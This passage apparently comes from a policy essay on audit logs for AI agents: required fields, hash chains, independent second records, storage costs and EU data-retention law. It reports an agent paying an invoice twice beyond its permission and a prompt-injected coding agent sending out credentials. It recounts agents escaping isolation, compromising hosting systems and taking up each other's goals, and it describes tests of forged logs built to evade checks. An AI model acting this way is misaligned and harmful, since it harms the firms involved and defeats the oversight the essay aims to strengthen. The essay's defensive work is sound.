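The first two rows show that the bank made the payment but A never received confirmation. The second payment has a new action identifier, so B's model requested it, rather than A's harness re-sending the first request. C's agent had sent the invoice again a minute and a half earlier. Both payments cite grant 5580. The accountant looks it up and finds that the employee had approved paying each invoice once, so the second payment exceeded the agent's permission.

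She could also prevent a repeat by having the harness query the bank about any payment whose outcome is unknown before it allows another for the same invoice.

The records show that the model paid after C resent the invoice, but not that the resending caused the payment. They also do not determine who should bear the loss. All of this assumes that the entries are accurate and complete.

### Removing one field at a time

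**Without the arguments**, the accountant would probably not notice the error in A's log. She would see two payments in a task meant to settle a week's invoices, which is what she would expect. Paying invoice 4471 twice would leave the same kind of record as paying 4471 and 4472 once each, so she could not tell from the log exactly what the agent did and to what. The bank could help in this case because it keeps its own record of the payee and the amount. If the agent had deleted files instead, there might be no other record to check.

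Without the correlation identifiers, `action_id` and `task_id`, she could still match the records by invoice number and see that A had paid twice. But she could not tell whether the harness had re-sent one request or the model had made two, and those problems need different repairs. She also could not tell which task C's invoice belonged to, because C might have sent it in answer to A's agent or as a routine reminder. Duplicate payments would be harder to identify at a firm that pays large invoices in instalments, because several correct payments would share an invoice number.

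**The permission reference** distinguishes two cases that otherwise look alike. In one, the employee approved one payment and the agent made two. In the other, the employee heard that the first payment had failed and approved a second, which would have produced a new grant. The `on_behalf_of` field contains the same name in both cases, so without the reference the accountant can't tell whether the agent exceeded its permission or a person made the mistake.

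Removing **the model version** does the least damage to this investigation, since every step above works without it. The accountant still finds the double payment but can't tell which version made it. That matters for what A does next. Suppose B had replaced its model two days earlier, and the new one was more likely to pay again after a timeout. A would want to check every payment since the change, but without the version it would not know where to start.

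Of these four items, the IETF list requires only a correlation identifier. A log that follows the list could still omit the other three, and omitting the arguments is the most likely to hide the error.

### Reasoning, prompts and risk scores

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Kainan and Hershman want session logs to include this reasoning, along with the prompts and tool calls. They argue that a company can question a human programmer weeks after a change but can't question an agent once its session ends. The reasoning may also show whether the agent was working on the task it was given. In the double payment case, it might show whether the model took the timeout as proof that no money had moved or mistook the second invoice for a new one, which the core fields can't distinguish.

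One argument against requiring reasoning traces is that a model's visible reasoning may differ from whatever led to its action, so an investigator could come away with a clear but wrong explanation. The problem is worse for the "decision rationale" on AWS's list if the model writes it specially for the log, because the agent under investigation is then supplying its own account. AWS also warns that reasoning traces can contain personal data and passwords, and model developers have commercial reasons to withhold the text. If courts began to rely on the traces, developers would have a reason to train models to write reasoning that looks innocent, which would make the traces less useful for spotting dangerous behaviour.

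Some evidence suggests that investigators can manage without a record of the agent's reasoning. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes a financial institution that included case numbers in its agent's tool calls, so it could trace a refusal to the documents and checks behind it. This is one institution, and its agent followed a fairly fixed procedure, but the trace satisfied the American legal duty to give reasons for refusals. I would leave reasoning out of the minimum fields, let firms keep it if they find it useful, and treat it as a lead to check against other records.

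The argument for **full prompts** is better because they show the model's input. *Clawed and Dangerous* describes a coding agent that reads a bug report with hidden instructions, then copies the developer's cloud credentials to an outside address. A log with only the twelve core fields would show which file the agent read and where it sent the contents, but not where the instructions came from. The developer might therefore blame the model and leave the bug report in place for the next agent to read.

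Text also mattered in a July 2026 incident that Kainan and Hershman recount. OpenAI models in internal security tests escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share, and OpenAI reported that agents had taken up goals from one another. A list of tool calls could show which systems the agents reached, but learning about the goals required reading the messages.

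Full prompts, however, are bulky and often private, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes them optional. *Agent Flight Recorder* offers the compromise of recording each source the agent consulted and a hash of its content. The developer could then find the bug report and check that nobody had edited it since the agent read it, as long as a copy still existed. A sector rule could reasonably require this for agents that read material from strangers and can also spend money or move data.

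**Risk scores** have support from both Kasselman and colleagues and *ComplianceAtlas*. If software blocks payments that score above 80 and lets one through at 79, the score explains why. But a 79 from one product can mean something different from a 79 from another, and two products' scales can even run in opposite directions, as priority levels in network logs do. A score is useless without the name and version of the software that produced it and the threshold that applied. Kasselman and colleagues require only assessments that influenced the decision. That limit is worth keeping, because a score that had no influence doesn't help answer any of the seven questions.

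### Additions for particular sectors

Some sectors need fields that others don't. A hospital needs to know which patient a record concerned and why someone opened it. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, a specification for health software, has a field for the purpose of use, with a list of reasons that users can extend. A lender would add the case number, and a software company would add the identifier of the code change.

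Software that reads the records can usually skip an extension it does not recognise, as IPFIX collectors do. IHE also provides for extensions that software must not skip, even if it does not recognise them. For example, if a bank added a field to mark test payments, a regulator's software that skipped the field would count those payments as real. Software that does not recognise the field should instead reject the record or set it aside for a person to read.

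Extensions also need an owner. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), part of the standard for medical images, took its audit fields from an IETF document, RFC 3881. The IETF stopped maintaining that document, the two sets of fields diverged, and other specifications still refer to the old one. The same could happen if sectors copied a core set of agent fields into their own rules. They would do better to refer to one maintained list and add fields to it without changing the meaning of existing ones.

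### Marking what nobody knows

A complete schema does not guarantee complete records. *OpenPort Protocol* lets a field be empty when the value is unavailable, for example when a bad password prevents the server from identifying the caller. Kasselman and colleagues require records to identify the user or system that the agent acts for only "when present". An empty field could therefore mean that there was no such user or system, that the software failed to record it, or that the firm removed it.

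Three reserved words, `none`, `unknown` and `withheld`, would separate these cases. An agent that starts itself every night without acting for anyone would have `none` in `on_behalf_of`. C might put `withheld` there to protect an employee. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* requires software that has not established who is calling to record that fact, and it does not count a fixed placeholder as an identity. Without this rule, a harness that wrote `default-user` in every record would pass an automatic check for empty fields.

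Firms could abuse `unknown`, so a rule would have to name the party that must know each value. The bank can reasonably enter `unknown` for the version of A's model, but A cannot, because B sends A the version with each reply, or could if A's contract required it.

An investigator should also not assume that a gap in the records proves an agent acted without permission. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log has no permission reference or correlation identifier for one email, and the authorisation server has lost its records for that hour. They call the case undecidable because the lost records may have included an approval for the email. They count the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. An authority that did the same could fine a firm for the missing records without guessing what they contained.

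## Checking that a record is true and complete

A's accountant reconstructed the double payment from records she assumed were true and complete. But A's harness could have left out the first payment, or recorded one that never happened, and still filled in every required field correctly. Truck logging devices and Volkswagen's diesel software have produced false records in the right format.

Most rules on logs address the narrower danger that someone will change a record later. Birkholz and colleagues sort the logging requirements of eleven laws and standards, from the EU AI Act to payment-card rules, into eleven common demands. These include protection against later changes but not an independent check that nothing is missing. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues also requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but sets no test for events that were never logged.

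### What a hash chain proves

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, in which the software calculates each entry's hash, or fingerprint, from the entry and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version that starts from zero, the software multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the payment in euros and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 2 to €850 |
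|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €18,400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | €250 | 050 | 650 |
| 3 | €18,400 | 750 | 950 |

An auditor who wrote down "750" last week will see that the log now ends in "950". A forger could get around the toy formula by choosing €1,250, which gives 050 again, but nobody knows how to do this with a modern hash function.

An auditor who kept no separate record of the fingerprints can't detect a forgery by checking that the chain is consistent, because the forger can recalculate every fingerprint after the altered entry. A digital signature makes this harder, since the forger needs a secret key, but whoever controls the harness may also control the key. The usual remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals.

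*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a test of these protections on a log of 10,000 entries, with tampering at ten places. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed tampering with the last entry because no later fingerprint depended on it. The researchers could detect this tampering when they also sealed the entries in batches of 100. Neither method could expose a complete alternative version of the log. A verifier needed fingerprints published outside the firm to detect one.

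Tamper evidence is cheap and adds little overhead, so a rule could reasonably require it. The full system added about 48 millionths of a second to each event and increased the size of a record from 272 to 512 bytes. Publishing one fingerprint per 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 for 100,000 events, and firms that can agree on a timestamping service may pay less. They could also use a public register of signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is now a finished IETF standard for such registers.

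But if A's harness never writes entry 3, the chain ends at 050 and is still valid. If the harness records €250 when the bank paid €850, the chain preserves the error. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and warns that nobody can trust what a harness writes after an attacker has taken over the machine.

### False logs with valid seals

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when a harness writes a false log from the start. They added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs they made aider leave out the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This was inevitable, because a hash chain can only detect changes made after an entry is written, but it is a useful demonstration for anyone who has been offered a signed log as an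 audit trail.

A review of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex and Gemini CLI, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the agent's own software wrote it. The other 13 lacked even that. A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, also found no such record. The review left out Claude Code because its source code is not public.

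SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, omitted some model replies from its log even though no one had tampered with it. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, it dropped replies for this reason, or because a call had an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so the log wasn't missing any completed action. But an investigator checking whether an agent had attempted something forbidden might have found no trace of the attempt. The problem was fairly specific to SWE-agent, which produced nearly all of the 33 misleading logs among the 365 unaltered logs the researchers checked.

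To test whether a careful reader could spot a false log, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, then removed, reworded or invented one item in copies of 115 logs. They refined the changes until a strong model, given the original and the copy side by side, could identify the altered one no more often than chance. Three models and a panel of people then judged logs one at a time.

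| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Clean logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from honest ones, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also wrongly flagged two in five honest logs. The models were much better at identifying what had gone wrong in a run, which they did in 74% to 91% of cases, so a log can be very useful for debugging and still be poor evidence of its own accuracy. The strongest models of December 2026 might detect more alterations, but a well-made false log may contain no sign that it is false.

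### Comparing the log with an outside record

The researchers instead used a separate ledger, written by a program the harness could not control. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared the harness's log with the ledger to find omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and inventions or rewordings, which appeared only in the log.

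On 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations. It flagged no invented or reworded items in the 84 clean logs. It reported omissions in 15 of those logs, all of them replies that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

Two further experiments show how to design such a check. In one, the researchers gave a model the rules and asked it to insert 100 fabrications that the comparison would miss. The check caught all 65 that used new wording but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from the log, because it tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version let each ledger entry match only one log entry. It caught all 50 attempts in the next round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

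In the other experiment, the harness changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the messages to the model contained the same false result as the log. The ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. In A's case, B's copy of the conversation could therefore show that the model had requested a payment, but only the bank could show that the money had moved.

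These results are strong for coding agents on short tasks. No task lasted more than seven minutes, all the runs took place in one team's sandbox, and the researchers created most of the falsehoods themselves. False alarms may be more common on unfamiliar logs. In an earlier set of runs with DeepSeek's model, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean logs under the exceptions named in advance, and only one after the researchers added more. It would probably need similar adjustment for payments and emails between firms.

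### What a firm's own log cannot establish

Zhao and colleagues give a more general reason for wanting an outside record. An auditor can check a firm's claim about its agents, such as "a person approves every external email", only after specifying four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The records **contradict** the claim if they show a single violation. They **support** it if there is evidence that they cover every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is **undecidable**, and the auditor should name the missing record. Support is much harder to establish than contradiction, because a single noncompliant email refutes a claim about all emails.

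Their proof, which is also behind the test for choosing fields, uses two different histories that leave the same records. Suppose an agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval, and logged them. In another history, it also sent *c* without approval and didn't log it. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log and must never be wrong has to answer "undecidable". Signatures and fingerprints don't help, because they cover the same two entries in both histories.

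Never being wrong is a demanding standard, and auditors of company accounts do not meet it either. A harness's log that had matched outside records for years would deserve some weight on a day when those records were missing. The proof also assumes that the agent's side could leave out a violation without changing any independent record. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests special hardware that could prove to outsiders which code a harness was running, which would make unlogged actions harder, though not impossible. But a firm has the strongest reason to leave something out when it has broken a rule, and that is when an investigator most needs the log. The law should therefore not accept a firm's log as sufficient proof that the log is complete.

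Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with the invented firm whose agent emailed a document to a press address. Its policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before each external email with an attachment. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the authorization server, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The gateway also calculates a hash of each attachment. Three of the emails from March 2026 show what the extra records add:

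| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tx-19` | Sent, with a reference to an approval | Approved three seconds earlier for the same recipient and attachment | Delivered, with the same recipient and attachment | Complies |
| `tx-23` | Sent after a confirmation in the agent's chat window | No approval | Delivered | Violates the policy |
| An extra email | No entry | No approval | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

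The violation in `tx-23` contradicts the firm's claim about March if the authorization server's log is complete. Without the gateway, nobody would know about the extra email, because the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies. But the gateway's record doesn't show whether the agent sent it, because people also use the agent's account. The firm could have avoided this doubt by giving the agent its own account.

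### Who can be a second writer

Zhao and colleagues recommend guidance that each deployment should name a second writer for every class of consequential action. The best second writer depends on the action. Another individual draft at the IETF similarly calls for records in which outsiders can detect omissions without the operator's cooperation.

| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
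|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment provider | The payee, the amount and whether the money moved | Why the agent paid |
| Mail gateway | The recipient, the attachment and the delivery | Messages sent by another route |
| Authorization server | Who approved what, and when | Whether the agent then acted, or what the approver understood |
| Model host | What the harness sent to the model and what the model replied | Whether the harness carried out the reply |

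A second record has to come from a source independent of the party whose honesty is in doubt. A mail gateway run by the firm's own IT department is enough if the worry is a faulty or hijacked agent, but the record should come from outside the firm if the firm itself may be dishonest. A model host's copy of the conversation is good evidence for checking another company's harness. Anthropic, however, makes both Claude Code and the models it normally runs on, so its copy would be weaker evidence in a dispute with Anthropic.

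A record can also be incomplete if the agent can act through a route that isn't logged. For example, a mail gateway gives a complete list of sent messages only if the agent cannot send them through a personal webmail account. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues blocked every network connection except the one through their logging program, and no outside connection succeeded.

A rule based on this evidence could require a deployer to do five things:

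1. Name a second writer for each kind of action that moves money, sends data outside the firm, changes permissions or destroys data.
2. Give the agent credentials that no person shares, and block routes that bypass the second writer.
3. Send an action identifier with each request, and choose services that store it with their own record of what happened.
4. Compare the two records regularly, in both directions, and keep an explanation of every mismatch.
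5. Give an outsider the latest fingerprint of the agent's log at fixed intervals, so that the firm cannot rewrite the log after a problem comes to light.

These duties would fall on A rather than on the bank, because a rule for agents can apply to A directly. A could meet the third duty by writing it into its contract with a payment provider, or by choosing a provider that already stores such identifiers. The deployer and the investigator would also need a right to see the second record, whoever writes it.

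### Matching the two records

Suppose A's harness had dropped the timed-out payment from its log. The bank's records would list two payments of €18,400 for invoice 4471, `a-901` and `a-903`, while A's log would list only `a-903`. Matching the records by action identifier would pair the two entries for `a-903` and leave `a-901` unmatched. Someone at A would then look up `a-901` and find the duplicate payment.

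When the identifiers match, the software should also compare the payee, the amount and the outcome. A's log might list the outcome as "unknown" where the bank's record says "succeeded", and A should correct the payment's status before it lets the agent try again. A nightly comparison would reveal the double payment the next morning, but A could prevent the loss by running the comparison before every repeat payment.

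Each entry should match only one entry in the other record. Otherwise A's harness could account for two payments with a single log entry, much as the copied sentences passed the check in *Hearsay*. When a harness automatically repeats a request, both attempts have the same action identifier, so the two firms also need to number the attempts or match them by time.

Older services may not store an agent's identifier, but the invented firm's gateway could still confirm `tx-19` from the recipient and the attachment's hash. This method works well for a document sent once but less well for a hundred identical payments.

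A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove dishonesty. A payment just before midnight may appear under different dates in the two records, and a request that never reached the bank will appear only in A's log. Even parties with a legal duty to use the same identifier often don't, as the EU found with derivatives. An authority should therefore punish a firm for failing to investigate mismatches rather than for having any.

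### Where no second writer exists

Some actions leave no record anywhere else, such as when an agent deletes files on the firm's own server or controls a robot with no network connection. PALA-1, a record format proposed in an individual IETF draft, is meant for machines that cannot reach an outside witness or whose owners' policies forbid it.

The deployer can often set up a second record that the agent doesn't write. The ledger in *Hearsay* recorded programs and file changes on an ordinary computer, and a firm could have its security team run similar software under credentials that the agent doesn't hold. This protects against a faulty agent, but less well against a dishonest firm.

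Where even this is impossible, the rule should require the deployer to say so in its documentation and to hand over a fingerprint of the log as soon as the machine can connect. It should also bar the deployer from advertising the log as complete. A gap in the log would then make a claim impossible to settle. For actions that are irreversible and dangerous, an authority could forbid the agent to act alone unless there is a second writer.

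### Cost, privacy and collusion

Cost seems a weak objection when a second party already keeps its own record. Banks have to keep payment records anyway, so their extra work is mainly storing an identifier and supplying the matching entries. A new ledger costs more. The one in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, and took 2.78 times as much in practice because some harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step. Explaining mismatches between the records may well cost more than storing the data.

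The checking software took only about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format and a short list of exceptions. A common format would have saved only those few lines per harness, so a government could require this kind of check without first standardising the whole log.

Services that don't already keep suitable records have less reason to cooperate. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service sign a receipt for each request it gets from an agent, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public register. A receipt is 467 bytes and takes less than half a millisecond of computing time, but Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero because services have no reason of their own to issue receipts. Since the technical burden is not the obstacle, this is an argument for some legal or commercial pressure.

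Privacy is a more serious problem. The bank already knows the payee and the amount, so keeping an identifier reveals little more to it. But if several services store the same task identifier, they can combine their records to follow what a person's agent did at each of them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the shared one so that only an auditor can read it. With different identifiers, A could still link the records, but an authority would need A's list to do the same. Encryption also leaves some information visible, as in Figuera's design, where outsiders can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same authorization. A rule should therefore require the second writer to keep only what is needed for the comparison, and should not require publication.

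Collusion can defeat any of these arrangements. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their design cannot help if all the parties conspire or if a service refuses to record what happened. Figuera notes that a public register might return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and each of the ten would still pass every check. The best protection is a second writer whose interests differ from the firm's. C would be a poor choice for A's payments because it gained from the duplicate. The bank would be better because it has little to gain from hiding a duplicate and has legal duties of its own.

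A third record can help to check the second writer. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model host's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and all of them matched the copies in their ledger exactly. Requiring a third record for every action would be excessive, but an authority could ask for one when it had reason to suspect the other two. Most gaps will probably have more ordinary causes, such as SWE-agent's rule of one tool call at a time, and two records are enough to find those.

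## Storing the records: volume, retention, privacy and access

A's accountant can compare her log with the bank's only if both still exist. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, so six months is a convenient period for estimating storage costs.

### What six months of records cost

Suppose a firm's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day with 50 tool calls each, and the harness writes one record per call. That makes 500,000 records a day. A's record of its first payment, with all twelve core fields, is just under 500 bytes. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* gives a similar size, 300 to 600 bytes, for a typical OpenTelemetry measurement with 10 to 15 attributes. Allowing 1 kB per record leaves room for longer identifiers and a fingerprint. A record that also holds the full text of messages and files might average 50 kB, though this is a guess, and a single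 PDF could be many times larger.

Over 183 days the small records take up 500,000 × 183 × 1 kB, or about 92 GB, which would fit on a phone. The large ones take up 50 times as much, about 4.6 TB.

Amazon's cloud charges separately for collecting, storing and searching logs, according to SigNoz's *CloudWatch Pricing Without the Confusion [Part 1]*, a guide by a monitoring company. CloudZero lists Amazon's prices for plain file storage in Virginia and puts other regions 10% to 30% higher. At these prices the firm would pay:

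| | Price per GB | Core fields only (92 GB) | Full content (4.6 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting six months of records | $0.50 | $46 | $2,288 |
| Storing them in the log service | $0.03 a month | $2.75 a month | $137 a month |
| One search through all of them | $0.005 | $0.46 | $23 |
| Storing them as ordinary files instead | $0.023 a month | $2.10 a month | $105 a month |
| Storing them in the slowest archive | $0.00099 a month | $0.09 a month | $4.53 a month |

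Collecting and storing the records in the log service costs about $10 a month for the small records and $520 for the large ones. Even the larger bill is about a sixth of a cent per task, and running the model almost certainly costs far more. Firms with a lot of data may pay less. AWS (2025) charges $0.50 per GB at first for logs from Lambda, a service that runs short programs, and the price falls to $0.05 as volume grows. Other monitoring services may charge more, and none of these figures includes staff costs.

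Most of the money goes on collecting the records, so keeping them longer is cheap. If the firm kept its core fields for two years, the storage charge would rise from about $3 to $11 a month.

Saving each record as a separate file can still make storage expensive. *Amazon S3* bills any file smaller than 128 kB as 128 kB in some of its cheaper storage classes. A firm that stored 1 kB records this way would pay for 11.7 TB, or about $146 a month instead of $1.14. It can avoid this by putting thousands of records in each file.

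### What sampling loses

A firm that kept records of only 5% of its tasks would store about 230 GB instead of 4.6 TB, which would still be enough to measure performance.

An auditor looking for rare violations would do much worse. Suppose the agents sent ten unapproved emails in six months, each in a different task. The chance that a 5% sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Sampling also prevents the auditor from finding omissions by comparing the log with a second writer's records. The bank would have a record of every payment, but if one were missing from A's log, the auditor couldn't tell whether the harness had wrongly left it out or the sampling had dropped it.

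The firm could choose tasks by a published rule, such as a formula applied to the task identifier, so that an auditor could work out which ones should be in the log, but a dishonest harness could apply the same rule. Another common method keeps the records of every task in which the harness logged an error. It would have kept the record of the double payment, because A's harness logged a timeout, but it would miss an email sent to the wrong person without an error.

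The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard, leaves room for sampling. It requires firms to log relevant inputs and outputs at a frequency that is technically feasible and sufficient to manage the risk. Its example is logging more often during a cyberattack. A legislator could be stricter and allow sampling only for content. Sampling the core fields would save the example firm less than $10 a month.

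The draft also requires the technical documentation to specify how the system responds to failures, such as the log running out of memory. A firm could comply by documenting that its agent keeps running without a log. Requiring the agent to stop would be safer for payments and deletions.

### Other people's data in the log

Privacy is a better reason than cost to limit what firms keep. *Clawed and Dangerous* describes agents that retain memory between sessions and can read files, run commands and use the network with their user's privileges. Whatever a tool returns goes back to the model, so a log that records full content will contain a copy of it, including the contents of any files the agent reads.

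Suppose A's agent searches an employee's mailbox for invoice 4471. The log might contain a colleague's message about sick leave or a supplier's bank details. If employees share the agent's memory, text from one employee's task could also appear in the log of another's. Many of the people who wrote these messages won't know that A uses an agent.

The rules that protected the originals also don't cover the logged copies. Engineers who could never open the mailbox may be able to read the log, and deleting an email doesn't delete the copy. EU data protection law lets people ask a firm to erase their data, except data the firm is legally required to keep. A law requiring firms to log full content would therefore weaken this right for everyone whose messages an agent had read.

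### Hashes, encryption and shorter retention

If a firm stores only a hash of a message or file, an investigator can check a surviving copy against it but cannot recover the contents if no copy survives. Hashing also keeps the contents less private than it appears to.

Anyone can guess a value, hash the guess and compare the result with the stored hash. There are only ten million amounts below €100,000, counting in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Email addresses, dates of birth and yes-or-no answers are also easy to guess. A standard letter is too, if only the diagnosis changes. A long contract is much safer, unless the person guessing has a copy and only wants to know whether the agent read it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hashing access tokens, which is safe because a good token is long and random.

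The usual defence is to add a secret random value before hashing. An outsider can't test guesses without the secret, and the firm can make the hash useless by destroying it. But A and the bank would have to share the secret to compare hashes, and an investigator would need it too. For a payment, it is simpler to record the amount and restrict who can read it.

Encryption works better for content that an investigator may need to read. The firm can keep this content in separate storage, as OpenTelemetry recommends, and encrypt it there. The core record then holds a reference to the content and a hash of it. If each task has a different key, the firm can erase one task's content, including any backups, by destroying that task's key. The log's hash chain should cover the hash rather than the content, so that lawful deletion doesn't look like tampering.

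Encryption protects the content if someone steals the store without the keys, but it doesn't stop a curious employee who has a key from reading it. If the firm loses a key, it can no longer read the evidence. Searching is also harder, because software usually has to decrypt the content first. Someone outside the engineering team should hold the keys and record every use.

The firm can also delete content sooner than core fields. If it kept content for 30 days and core fields for 183, it would store about 0.83 TB at a time instead of 4.6 TB. But some harms take months to notice. If a rejected applicant complains in the third month, the core fields will still show what the agent did, but the CV it read will be gone. A firm should therefore stop deleting anything related to a complaint or incident as soon as one arises, and if its agents make decisions about people, it may need to keep the content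 until the deadline for complaints has passed.

None of this establishes how long a law should require firms to keep records. Kasselman and colleagues leave the retention period to each firm's security policy. That works when a firm keeps records for its own protection, but an applicant has no say in the policy.

### Why the Data Retention Directive failed

The EU has already tried a general duty to keep records. Its 2006 Data Retention Directive required phone and internet companies to store data on everybody's communications for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use it against serious crime. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

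The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help, but it objected that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary. Even without content, such data can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships. Storing it interfered with privacy whether or not anyone looked at it, and giving the authorities access interfered further.

The defects the Court listed are a useful checklist for a law on agents' logs:

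| Defect in the directive | What a law on agents' logs could do |
|---|---|
| It covered everyone, with no link to serious crime and no exception for professional secrecy | Cover only agents that can cause specified harms, and protect lawyers' and doctors' files |
| It set no objective limits on who could use the data and for which offences | Name the authorities and the purposes |
| It required no prior review by a court or independent body | Require such a review before an authority reads content |
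| It set one range of 6 to 24 months for all types of data | Set separate periods for core fields and content, and give reasons |
| It let companies weigh cost when choosing security, and did not ensure that they destroyed the data or kept it in the EU | Set security rules, a deletion date and a permitted location |

The judgment doesn't make every logging duty unlawful. The directive affected almost the whole European population, whereas records of companies' purchasing agents mostly reveal business dealings. But if a personal assistant reads someone's email, books their travel and orders their medicine, the core fields of its records alone could reveal as much as phone records. A duty to keep full content would be riskier still. The Court found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not give access to the content of communications.

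### What later rulings allow

The Court has since allowed more data retention. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) traces the main steps. In 2016 the Court barred national laws that required general retention to fight crime, but allowed retention targeted at serious crime, for example by limiting the people and types of data it covered. In 2020 it accepted general retention during a genuine threat to national security, for a limited time and with independent review. It also ruled that authorities could use the data only for the purpose that had justified keeping it or for a more important one. By the same logic, a government that required agents' logs for safety could not search them for a less important purpose, such as enforcing minor fines.

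In 2024 the Court went further for IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. It allowed governments to make companies keep everyone's addresses, even for ordinary offences, if a "genuinely watertight separation" prevents anyone from combining them with other data to learn about a person's private life. *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), a September press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar wants to extend this approach to all traffic and location data. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were then starting their deliberations.

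Even if the judges agree with him, watertight separation would work badly for agents' logs. An investigator usually needs to know both what an agent did and for whom, and separation would keep those two facts apart for the whole retention period.

Szpunar's more relevant criticism of the Belgian law was that it sometimes let companies decide which data to keep and for how long. The AI Act leaves similar choices to providers. It covers fewer systems and serves a different purpose, so it would not necessarily fail for this reason, but his criticism is a good argument for a closed list of fields, which specifies what a firm must record and limits what the law can make it record.

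Legal experts disagree about whether strict access rules can make up for broad retention. Robinson (2023) argued that no access rules, however strict, could make up for blanket retention. The 2024 ruling weakened that argument for IP addresses, but the argument still seems right for records that reveal someone's private life. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that some members of an EU expert group would rather target access than retention.

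The same briefing finds little hard evidence that retention works. In a 2020 study for the Commission, law enforcement bodies could not give reliable figures on how many cases depended on the data. A 2026 study of 11 EU countries did find that crime fell after retention laws took effect, but only after at least a year. Crime apparently fell because people felt watched, not because the police caught more offenders. A law on agents' logs should require authorities to track from the start how often they request records and whether the records resolve the inquiry.

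Privacy groups prefer a "quick freeze", an order to preserve data that a company already has. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), the EU police and justice agencies object that companies routinely delete traffic data before a request arrives. Phone companies at least keep some records for billing, but an agent harness with logging turned off has no records to freeze. A freeze could work well for content if firms already had to keep the core fields.

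### Who holds the records and who may ask

Firms could keep their own records and produce them on request, report only incidents, or send everything to a central store like the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Incident reports reveal the least about people who have done nothing wrong, but an authority learns only what firms notice and admit. If A never spotted the double payment, there would be no report. With a central store, the authority could find patterns that no single firm can see, and the cost might be affordable if the store held only core fields. A thousand firms like the one in the example would produce about 180 billion records a year. At the Consolidated Audit Trail's rough cost of $1.60 per million events, that is about $290,000, though a new system would also have large fixed costs. Privacy is the greater obstacle. Even the annulled directive left the data with the phone companies,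 whereas a central store would give the government a copy of everything and let thieves steal it all from one place.

The best default is for the firm to keep the records. The firm might delete or alter them before a request arrives, but this is harder to hide if an outsider holds a fingerprint of the records and a second party writes its own. The authority can then use incident reports to decide where to look.

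The rule also needs to say who can ask for what. One possible scheme, in which the time limits are only suggestions, would be:

| Who asks | Grounds | What the firm must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory authority | A reported incident or credible complaint | Stop deleting the related records | 24 hours |
| Supervisory authority | The same, or a planned inspection | Produce core fields for named tasks or a short period | 3 working days |
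| Supervisory authority or police | A reasoned request that a court or independent body has approved | Produce the content of named tasks | 10 working days, or less in an emergency |
| An affected person or firm | Evidence that a particular action affected them | Produce the core fields for that action | One month |

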